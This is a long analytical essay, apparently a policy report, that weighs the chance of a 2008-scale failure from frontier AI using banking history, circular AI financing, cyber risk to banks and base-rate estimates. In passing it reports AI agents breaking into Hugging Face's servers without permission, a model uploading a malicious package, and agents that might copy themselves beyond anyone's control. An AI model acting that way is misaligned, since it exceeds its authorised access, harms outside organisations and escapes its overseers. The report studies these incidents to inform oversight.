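However, patching has a poor record once the fault is on other people's machines. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher stopped the spread, partly by luck, by registering a web domain that the program was checking.

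Switching off a model cuts off everyone who depends on it, so the people in charge may hesitate to do it. A central bank acting as lender of last resort does the opposite, lending in a panic to keep payments and credit flowing. Spare computing capacity and a tested substitute model, kept ready, would be closer to emergency lending. Mehta proposes an AI version of the living will, a plan written in advance for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. It would reveal what depends on the model, which would help to show where spare capacity and substitutes are needed. The plan would need rehearsal, since even a living will that regulators had worked on for years did not decide what happened to Credit Suisse.

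Defenders need models of their own in an emergency. When Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, it first tried the leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for approved defenders. It would be better to approve hospitals and electricity companies before an attack than during one.

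In June 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise for an AI security incident. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook for companies to share information about such incidents. Mehta proposes going further by setting up working groups for each type of threat, with agreed steps for isolating networks and revoking access. Regular exercises would measure how long the groups took to assess a report and how long an intruder stayed in a system. As Northern Rock showed, an exercise achieves little unless someone fixes the problems it exposes.

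Officials would also have to work out quickly whether AI was the cause. In November 2026 technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary faults, including a router installation at the regulator and a software bug at the bank. Shutting down AI models that day would not have fixed these faults, and it would have cut off any organisation using the models to recover.

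## AI investment and cyberattack as routes to a financial crisis

The AI incidents of 2026 did damage that a few companies could absorb. Finance can turn a modest shock into a much larger loss, as it did when house prices fell before the 2008 crisis. AI could start that process if investors lost money they had borrowed to bet on it, or if attackers used it to stop banks from making payments. Preventing the first is mainly a job for financial regulators, while preventing the second depends partly on how AI developers secure and release their models.

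### From data centres to banks

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, used to pay for new ones mostly out of profits. Profits are still strong, but spending has outgrown them. Hyperscalers now account for 10% of the investment-grade bonds that companies issue worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expect private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, to play a rapidly growing part as well.

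A data-centre loan can work like a mortgage on an office block. A company set up for one project borrows from a fund, builds the data centre and repays the loan from a technology company's rent. The fund raises money from insurers and pension funds, and often also borrows from banks. If the tenant stops paying, the loss falls first on the fund and its investors, and reaches the banks only if it is large.

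Banks have lent a great deal to such funds. Portfolio.hu's *Vészjósló figyelmeztetés* (2025) reports an IMF estimate that American and European banks had $4.5 trillion of exposure to hedge funds, private credit and other non-bank financial firms, or about 9% of their loans. Only some of that money has gone into AI. The IMF noted that these loans often earn banks a higher return on capital than ordinary business loans, because their collateral lets the bank hold less capital against them. Before 2008, conduits appealed to banks because they also reduced the capital banks had to hold.

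A fund in trouble can also draw on credit its bank has already promised, just when the bank would prefer to lend less. Dnews' *Η σιωπηλή ανάδυση των nonbanks και η επιρροή τους στις διεθνείς αγορές* describes a 2025 IMF test of what would happen if non-bank firms drew their credit lines in full during a severe downturn. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets would fall by more than one percentage point at 10% of American banks and 30% of European ones.

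### Circular financing

In some of the largest AI deals, a company invests in its own customer, so its investment and its sales depend on the same business. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend $50 billion on the cloud company's computers over five years. The cloud company then borrows $30 billion to build a data centre for the developer. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its investment and the expected sales at once, and still owes the $30 billion.

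The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the total at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. In November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*, 2026).

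About $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt is associated with the companies receiving the investment, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. That $320 billion includes debt guaranteed by the investors and debt kept off the main balance sheet. The guarantees resemble the promises that banks made to their conduits, because the stronger company bears the loss if the weaker one fails.

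Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, and a developer with enough paying users can meet its commitments, so these "circular" deals are not necessarily a trick. The deals are risky because of their size. OpenAI's annualised revenue in late November was about $50 billion, so the $1.4 trillion in commitments equals 28 years of its sales at that rate. Several companies share the commitments, which run for years, and their revenue may grow quickly. But it could grow and still fall far short of their targets.

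### When a crash becomes a crisis

Share prices can fall a long way without causing a banking crisis. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was mild. Most shareholders had used their own money, so they became poorer without defaulting on debts. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that bubbles did far more damage when a credit boom had fuelled them.

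*Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen, uses data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 to estimate the risk of a financial crisis after debt and asset prices both rise fast. It counts a three-year period as a boom if growth in business debt, relative to the size of the economy, was in the top fifth of the sample and growth in share prices was in the top third, and it applies the same test to household debt and house prices. The chance of a crisis within three years of a boom was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices were growing unusually fast.

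The AI boom probably meets the price condition in the United States. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by more than 70% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. The debt condition is harder to meet, because the study counts the borrowing of all non-financial businesses. The circular deals total $650 billion over roughly three years, which is about 2% of one year's American output. Late in 2025 the Federal Reserve reported that the debts of American businesses and households, relative to output, were near their lowest in two decades. AI borrowing has grown since then, but it would have to grow much more, or other companies would have to borrow more too, before the study's 40% applied. Debt can still be dangerous when the national total is low, if it is concentrated among a few lenders. The study's data also cannot be used to estimate how often a boom in one industry ends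 in a crisis.

International bodies have become more worried as the debt has grown. According to Realtid's *IMF*, the IMF's chief economist said in October 2025 that equity was funding most of the boom, so a correction would not necessarily spread through the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF still said that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, was describing AI financing as "increasingly leveraged" in *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*. The BIS's annual report compared the boom with earlier investment manias in canals, railways and dot-com companies. Fortune pointed out that each ended in a recession.

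The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created to watch for risks that cross borders, also issued a warning in August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that borrowing in share and bond markets was interacting with high prices and AI optimism in ways that could amplify a fall (FSB (2026)). Realtid reports that the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on a few AI companies, lost money in July, faced demands for more collateral and had to sell. This was a small example of the forced selling that hurt banks in 2008.

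Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* reports that in October the IMF estimated that disappointing AI profits could leave world output 0.4% lower by 2028. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the shortfall would be about $480 billion a year and would take more than six years to add up to the $3 trillion needed for a 2008-scale failure. The IMF warned that debt could make the shock worse. It also tested banks against a combination of an AI correction, an energy shock and higher inflation. Most held up, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended with too little capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

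A large enough stock market crash could cost $3 trillion in lost output even without a banking crisis. Gita Gopinath, a former IMF deputy head, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would now cost American households over $20 trillion. She expected the resulting cut in their spending to reduce growth by about two percentage points. If American output stayed 2% below its previous path, the cumulative loss would exceed $3 trillion in about five years. Americans hold far more of their wealth in shares than they did in 2000, so the mild recession of 2001 may be a poor guide to the effects of a similar crash today.

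Private credit is less vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding than the borrowing that failed in 2008. Bear Stearns had to renew much of its borrowing every night, whereas most investors in private credit funds cannot withdraw their money on demand. Some funds aimed at the public allow limited withdrawals, but by April 2026 large ones had restricted them (The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*). These restrictions keep a fund from having to sell loans at low prices, but they may frighten investors in other funds. A European Central Bank simulation found that even a severe shock to private credit would cause only "limited" direct losses at eurozone financial firms (FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*).

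Governments are less able to respond to a financial crisis than they were in 2008. Vamvakidis and Wu point to high public debt, rising inflation and higher borrowing costs. Investors fled to US government bonds in 2008, which raised the bonds' value as collateral. If government bonds and AI shares fell together, banks would lose on both and governments would pay more to borrow for a rescue.

### Who would be responsible for a bust

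A bad enough bust could meet all three conditions for a 2008-scale failure: a loss of at least $3 trillion, harm that spreads, and oversight that could have prevented it. Supervisors already know of the danger and have tools to reduce it. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend capital requirements and concentration limits on banks' exposure to AI and private credit. If regulators ignored that advice and banks failed, the result would closely resemble 2008.

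A financial crisis caused by an AI investment bust would be a failure of financial regulation. Better tests for biological weapons or tighter control of AI companies' internal models would not stop an insurer from lending too much to a data centre. Counting every AI bust as a failure of frontier AI governance would make the case for "another 2008" look stronger than it is.

The two overlap if a safety failure starts the bust. If a government made a developer withdraw a model that had caused serious harm, the developer would lose much of its revenue and be unable to pay for the computing it had promised to buy. Investors who had guaranteed its obligations would then have to pay. Anthropic's suspension in June 2026 lasted only weeks. A longer one at a company with large debts could do financial damage that competent oversight of the model might have prevented.

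### An attack on the banks

The IMF and the FSB both issued warnings about AI and bank security in the months after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that advanced models make it more likely that attackers will find and target weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time. A longer IMF note in June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), expressed more concern about the speed and breadth of attacks than about new kinds of attack.

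In his August letter, Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that he told banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for several firms being disrupted at once. He also asked authorities to support the safe release of models (FSB (2026)), which takes a financial watchdog into AI policy. But neither the FSB nor the IMF can order a bank to fix its software or a developer to delay a model. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that many countries have no rules for deploying advanced models.

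A cyberattack can leave a bank short of cash even if its loans are sound. If the attacked bank can receive payments but not send them, money piles up there and other banks run short. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee simulated this for the five American banks that send the most payments. When any one of them couldn't send payments for a day, banks holding an average of 38% of the rest of the sector's assets ran unusually short of cash.

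Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2023, when ransomware, a program that locks up data until the victim pays, hit the American securities arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit could not settle trades in US government bonds normally and for a time owed BNY Mellon, another bank, $9 billion. Its parent supplied money, and the trouble did not spread.

A central bank, as lender of last resort, is well equipped for this kind of emergency. An attack that corrupted records, so that nobody could prove who owned what, would be harder to handle. Depositors at other banks that used the same software might withdraw their money before anyone knew whether their records were safe. An attack would probably have to cause a lasting loss of confidence like this to cost $3 trillion, since a few days without payments would cost far less.

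OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated much of the skill such an attack needs, but breaking into a bank, staying hidden and corrupting its backups would take more. No publicly known attack using a frontier model has caused a large loss at a bank. In April 2024 the IMF estimated that extreme losses from a single cyber incident had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold.

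Defenders have less time than they used to. Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70% of the cases reported in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, and that this share has more than doubled since 2021. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the share rose by 20 percentage points over the past year. It was already about 50% before the models of 2026 appeared, so they cannot explain the whole increase since 2021. Better models also help banks find flaws in their own systems, but a bank may need weeks to test a repair on a system that handles payments, while an attacker can use the flaw immediately.

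If an attack of this kind cost $3 trillion, it would be much easier to classify as a failure of frontier AI governance than an investment bust would. It would spread by definition, and a developer's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its decision to release the model could each have determined whether it happened. It would be harder to judge whether the attack was preventable if the attackers had used an open-weight model from a country outside the supervisor's reach. If they had used an old flaw that the banks had neglected to fix, bank supervisors would deserve much of the blame.

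### Crises at machine speed

Banks' use of AI could also harm other banks without a cyberattack. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) calls for supervisors to find out which firms depend on which AI systems, partly because similar systems may trade in the same direction. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so supervisors could not assume that banks were safe just because they used different models.

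*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI could speed up financial crises. In a panic, each firm must decide whether to keep lending or withdraw its money. Staying is profitable if the others stay, but if they are about to leave, the first to leave loses least. AI systems can watch for signs that others are leaving and act on them almost at once, so a run that once took days might take minutes or hours. The same systems may make markets calmer in ordinary times, which would falsely reassure supervisors.

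If a run lasted only an hour, authorities would have no time to arrange a rescue over a weekend, as they did in 2008. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions. They also propose that authorities have their own AI systems that can communicate with the banks' systems. However, banks might take more risk if they could count on automatic lending.

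The argument is theoretical, and fast trading has so far caused brief disruptions, not crises. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. The firms involved had lost little by then, so nobody had to stop lending. A fast run on banks that were short of capital would not reverse so easily. Whether such a run counted as a failure of AI governance would depend on what the models did. If a bank let a sound model trade with too much borrowed money, that would be a problem for the bank's supervisor, but a hidden fault in a model used by many banks would be partly the developer's responsibility.

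### What a bust would do to AI oversight

An investment bust could also change the risk of a later AI disaster. Developers short of money might cut safety work that brings in no revenue, or release models sooner. There is some precedent in Microsoft, which disbanded its ethics and society team in early 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Outside testers that rely on donations could also lose funding. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a charitable fund that had supported a good deal of AI safety research closed. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later separated, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

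A bust might instead lower the risk by slowing AI development, since the best models need vast amounts of computing power. Supervisors would then have more time to hire staff and write rules. The evidence for this is weaker, because no comparable bust has happened since developers began training models on this scale. Development would probably slow less than investment, because the existing data centres would remain after a crash and their new owners could rent them out cheaply, much as telephone companies did with the fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com boom.

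## How likely a 2008-scale failure is

Oversight of frontier AI has several of the faults that oversight of banking had before 2008. How worrying that is depends on whether those faults caused the crisis and how often such faults lead to disaster. The causes of the crisis are still disputed, and people who compare AI with 2008 seldom ask how often equally poor oversight has not led to disaster.

### The argument over what caused 2008

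The six Democratic appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission signed its main report, which put much of the blame on weak regulation, and the four Republican appointees dissented.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, the three dissenters on the Commission, listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, starting with a worldwide glut of cheap credit and ending with the panic of September 2008 and the damage it did to the economy. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, described the ten as "individually necessary and together sufficient" in his *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2011). All three rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations.

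Hennessey and colleagues' best evidence comes from abroad. Britain, Spain, Ireland and Australia also had housing bubbles, and some countries with bubbles made little use of American-style securitisation. Large financial firms failed in Germany, Iceland and Britain under different supervisors, often with stricter rules. This evidence weakens the case for blaming American deregulation more than the case for blaming supervision in general. Hennessey and colleagues put more weight on inadequate international standards for capital and liquidity, which regulators also wrote.

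In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) blames American housing policy for the 2008 crisis. From 1992 the government pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders to make more loans to people on modest incomes. Wallison argues that this led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and that the crisis would not have happened without them. He doubts that shadow banking was to blame, because many strictly regulated banks failed too. He also points out that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps.

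Laeven and Valencia (2026) estimate in *Systemic Banking Crises Database* that Ireland lost 108% of a year's output over the four years of its crisis, compared with 30% for the United States. Ireland's losses are hard to reconcile with Wallison's claim that other countries' bubbles caused only small housing losses.

Avery and Brevoort (2015), in *The Subprime Crisis*, tested the housing-policy explanation. Two of the policies Wallison blames favoured loans in neighbourhoods that generally had incomes below a set share of the local median. Neighbourhoods just below that cutoff should resemble those just above it, except that lenders had an extra reason to lend in the ones below. If the policies had caused the bad loans, outcomes should have been clearly worse just below the cutoff. They found little sign of this. Areas that relied more on lenders covered by one of the policies, the Community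 Reinvestment Act, had fewer late payments. The comparison could miss a policy that lowered lending standards everywhere at once, which is part of what Wallison alleges, but it leaves his explanation with little support.

The three-member dissent is the account most relevant to AI. If all ten causes were necessary, poor oversight could not have produced the crisis without cheap credit, heavy borrowing and a panic. AI developers face counterparts to some of the ten, such as correlated risks and a shock that hits many firms at once, but no direct counterpart to a bank's need to renew its borrowing every night. On this account, even if all five blind spots were found in AI, many of the causes of the 2008 crisis would still be missing.

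### A comparison chosen for its ending

People study the supervisors of 2006 because a crash followed, and rarely study supervisors who knew just as little in a decade without a crash. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes a related problem, hindsight. After 2008 it was clear that subprime mortgages inside structured securities had been the main channel of the crisis, but beforehand they were one of an almost unlimited number of signals, most of them false alarms. Anyone who looks for the faults of 2008 in another industry already knows which signals to pick, and will probably find some of them.

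Civil aviation has had similar faults without a disaster on this scale. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. New software could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. After the first crash, in October 2018, the regulator estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes would follow over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the planes keep flying until the second crash, in March 2019. Boeing had measured its own risk, every plane shared the weakness, and officials had failed to act on a warning. The crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Together, these losses come to less than a hundredth of the $3 trillion threshold. The harm was limited because a crash can kill only the people on board and nearby, and because regulators grounded the whole fleet within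 days once they decided to act.

Nuclear power has also stayed below the threshold, although by some estimates the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents each cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

But a list of only the technologies that turned out well would be as selective as a list containing only 2008. American regulators approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995, with a label suggesting that its slow release might reduce abuse. Between 1999 and 2021, nearly 280,000 Americans died of overdoses involving prescription opioids. If each death is valued at $13 million, the loss is about $3.6 trillion. Many of the victims had also taken other drugs, and it is debatable how many of the deaths regulators could have prevented. Still, this is arguably a failure on the scale of 2008, in an industry that must test its products before selling them. The deaths accumulated over two decades, so a forecaster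 who watches only for a sudden crash could miss a similar failure.

### How AI differs from banking

Mehta names several differences between AI and banking, and they don't all point the same way.

AI developers have no equivalent of a balance sheet that an auditor could use to check a model's capability, so supervisors are more likely to miss a danger. But a failure is also less likely to spread, because it doesn't pass through balance sheets as bank losses do, and a faulty model doesn't automatically bankrupt the people who use it.

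No market puts a price on a developer's safety, so supervisors lack one possible source of warning, though markets gave little warning before 2008. In early 2007, the cost of insuring against a big bank's default was near its lowest ever. When lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, their withdrawal destroyed it within a week. On balance, the absence of such a market for AI developers probably lowers the risk slightly.

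AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit booms build over years, so AI supervisors have less time to understand a danger. This shorter time raises the risk more than anything else on the list, although people also discover faults sooner. AI developers had several frightening incidents in the summer of 2026 alone, whereas a bank might take a decade to learn that its mortgage model was wrong.

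Mehta also answers the objection that bank-style ratios for AI would provide "false assurance" by saying that regulators should treat them as measurements to test and correct in pilot exercises. That is sensible, but investors relied on AAA ratings for years before a nationwide fall in house prices tested them.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will cause a sudden disaster of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate what a model can do from what people allow it to do. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A model capable of wrecking a power grid does no harm until somebody gives it control of the grid. The operator could then restrict which settings it may change, monitor it and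 keep a manual override. AI gives attackers better tools, but defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from AI, but at a pace that institutions can mostly keep up with. They want governments to focus on making society resilient.

The events of 2026 fit much of this argument. Ordinary defences limited the damage, as when PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package that Claude had uploaded. But a hospital that is slow to adopt AI is protected only from failures of its own system, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without its permission. Developers have also adopted AI very quickly, and Anthropic has thousands of internal agents. The argument is therefore weakest for internal deployment and for attacks on outsiders, where the worst incidents of the year occurred.

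In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development soon escapes human control. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived and spread within a few years, and that governments should watch for a secret, AI-driven acceleration of research. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon such systems will arrive, and the record of banking or aviation can't settle that.

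### Base rates

Laeven and Valencia count 164 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. An episode normally qualifies if the banking system is in serious distress and the government responds with at least three of six measures, such as nationalising large banks or guaranteeing their debts. Across roughly 165 countries, that gives a base rate, or historical frequency, of about 1.8% per country per year. Danielsson and Uthemann, who used an earlier edition of the data, put the rate for a typical OECD country at one year in 43, or 2.3%.

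The American crisis was ordinary relative to the size of the country's economy. It cost 30% of a year's output, slightly below the median of 31.75% for high-income countries, and more than 60 other crises cost at least as large a share. It stood out because the American economy is large and many other countries had crises at the same time.

Thirty percent of American output in 2007 was about $4.3 trillion. Japan's 1997 crisis cost 45% of a year's output, roughly $2 trillion at the time and perhaps $4 trillion in today's prices. Each of the others seems to have cost less than $1.5 trillion, so only one or two of the 164 crises were large enough to pass the test on their own.

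These figures are uncertain. Laeven and Valencia warn that the output losses may include the effects of other shocks. Crises also cluster, so 50 countries in crisis at once are not 50 independent observations. The count also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets when it failed in 2023, but the episode doesn't count as a crisis, partly because emergency lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, below the 5% cut-off.

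A technology that has never had a disaster needs a different method, since a rate of zero would be overconfident. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then takes account of the clean record. After *n* years without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

10 / (*n* + 11)

The nuclear, aviation and AI figures below use this rule, and the others use the historical rate.

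| Comparison | Record | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Typical OECD country: any systemic banking crisis | One year in 43 | 21% |
| Banking worldwide: a crisis costing $3 trillion | One or two in 56 years | 16–30% |
| American prescription drugs: a failure costing $3 trillion | One arguable case since 1938 | 11% |
| Nuclear power: the same | None in about 70 years | 12% |
| Civil aviation: the same | None in about 100 years | 9% |
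| Frontier AI since ChatGPT: the same | None in 4 years | 67% |

The 67% is not a credible forecast, because four years without a disaster provide so little information that the result comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. The 9% for aviation is also much too high, because the damage a plane crash can do is limited. The reason a technology has avoided disaster is better evidence of its risk than the number of years it has done so.

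Banking has the worst record of the industries in the table, partly because of its heavy borrowing and its runs. Like banks, AI firms share hidden weaknesses. But AI also resembles aviation, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. The chance of failure depends on current conditions as well as an industry's average record. For example, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a financial crisis within three years of a debt-fuelled boom at about 40%.

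### What forecasters have said

Several groups have published forecasts of disasters caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In 2025 FRI published biosecurity experts' forecasts about epidemics that people cause deliberately or by accident.

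| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2.1% for superforecasters, 12% for AI experts |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| FRI biosecurity study, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, per year | Median 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems |

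None of these forecasts matches the three-part test for a 2008-scale failure. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 3,500 times the 230,000 deaths that would count as 2008-scale. A forecaster could therefore think deaths on the tournament's scale are nearly impossible and still expect a 2008-scale failure. The forecasts also don't cover whether competent oversight could have prevented the disaster. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked whether AI would be mainly responsible if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, but the answer doesn't give the chance of such a catastrophe.

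The biosecurity study comes closest. If AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, the extra 1.2 points add up to about 11% over ten years. The experts thought safeguards, including stronger protections on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could lower the yearly risk to 0.4%, which would cut the ten-year addition to about 1%. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and 100,000 deaths alone would fall short of the threshold. But on these figures, the experts expected good safeguards to remove nearly all the risk that such models would add. FRI reported that an OpenAI model had already met the study's condition by April 2025, which the median expert had not expected before 2030.

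The forecasters' record on AI gives little reason to trust either end of the range. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't show they also underestimated how much harm it would do.

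### A worked estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because they rest on neither a good set of past cases nor a tested theory. The spread of answers from different comparisons supports them. A calculation is still useful if it shows which assumptions drive the answer. The chance of a 2008-scale failure within ten years is

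*P* = *t* × *s* × *c*

where

- *t* is the chance of at least one triggering failure, meaning a preventable AI failure that does more than $1 billion of damage or kills more than 50 people;
- *s* is the chance that, if there are any such failures, at least one spreads and does serious harm well beyond where it began;
- *c* is the chance that, after such a failure has spread, nobody contains it before it costs $3 trillion.

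The inputs below are illustrative rather than measured. The last column shows the results of changing one factor at a time while holding the other two at middle values (60% for *t*, 22% for *s* and 8% for *c*).

| Factor | Low | High | Effect on the ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, *t* | 40% | 90% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Spread, *s* | 10% | 50% | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| Failed containment, *c* | 2% | 30% | 0.3% to 4.0% |
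| All three together | – | – | 0.08% to 13.5% |

A triggering failure seems fairly likely. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which did not involve AI, caused over $5 billion of damage, and AI models have already broken into real organisations by accident. Whether a failure would spread is harder to judge. Models from four developers misbehaved in tests that a single company built, which shows that shared faults exist, but the harm stayed small.

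Failed containment moves the result most, because its high value is 15 times its low one. The low value comes from the sizes of past cyber incidents. Losses of this kind often follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss above *x* also exceeds *y* is

(*x* / *y*)^*α*

A smaller *α* means that extreme losses are more common. Maillart and Sornette (2010) found an *α* of about 0.7 for the number of people affected by data breaches. If a failure that has spread costs at least $10 billion, and the same *α* applies to money, the chance that the loss reaches $3 trillion is (1/300)^0.7, or about 2%. At an *α* of 0.5 it would be 6%. These estimates are speculative because they extend a pattern in data breaches to losses of trillions of dollars, and losses from an AI system that evades control might not follow that pattern at all.

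The high value allows for failures that keep spreading by themselves. Covid-19 cost the world more than $10 trillion, and no authority could end it by decree. An engineered epidemic, or AI agents copying themselves across computers nobody controls, could be similarly hard to stop.

With all three factors at their middle values, the ten-year chance is about 1%. That figure is too low for someone who is unsure which values are right, because all three factors will probably be high together if AI turns out to be more capable and harder to control than expected. Someone who thinks the all-low and all-high cases are equally likely should average their results, which gives 6.8%. If they give the all-high case only a one-in-four chance, the weighted average is 3.4%, and most of that risk still comes from the all-high case.

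A probability of a few per cent over ten years therefore seems reasonable, though a careful person could defend anything from 0.1% to more than 10%. This excludes an investment bust that wasn't caused by an AI safety failure, because that would mainly be a failure of financial regulation. At 3%, the expected loss is at least $90 billion, or 9,000 times CAISI's annual budget.

### Updating on the near misses of 2026

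New evidence should change an estimate in proportion to how much better one hypothesis explains it than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone put the chance of a 2008-scale AI failure within ten years at 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. During the year, models broke into outside systems, and OpenAI misjudged several early warnings. If such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if a failure was coming and a 45% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2.

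The incidents also did little damage, and the companies stopped some of their work to repair the faults. Suppose that, given the incidents, an outcome this mild had a 76% chance in a world heading for disaster and a 95% chance otherwise. The ratio of those chances is 0.8. Multiplying it by the earlier ratio of 2 gives 1.6, so the odds become 4.8 to 97, a probability of 4.7%. The 76% and 95% are also illustrative. The worked estimate already takes the incidents into account, so applying the 1.6 to it would count them twice.

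The mild outcome is only slightly reassuring, because most failures stop early even in a dangerous industry. Long-Term Capital Management's near-collapse in 1998 did little lasting damage, but the banking crisis of 2008 still followed ten years later.

The four developers' disclosures about Irregular's tests had a common cause, so once someone knows about the first, the other three add much less evidence. It is easy to count the same evidence twice by treating them as independent. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each, that mistake would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 33%.

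A company's response to a near miss may reveal more than the near miss itself. Airlines have become very safe partly because investigators publish the causes of accidents and regulators make every operator fix them. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that led to the Hugging Face attack, but most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI. If its agents escaped again in the same way, the ratio would be well above 2, because working repairs would have made a repeat unlikely.

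## Which measurements would settle the question

The chance of a 2008-scale AI failure is uncertain largely because nobody has measured most of what it depends on. Better measurements could reduce that uncertainty, though none could prove in advance that a disaster will or won't happen.

### What "settle" can mean

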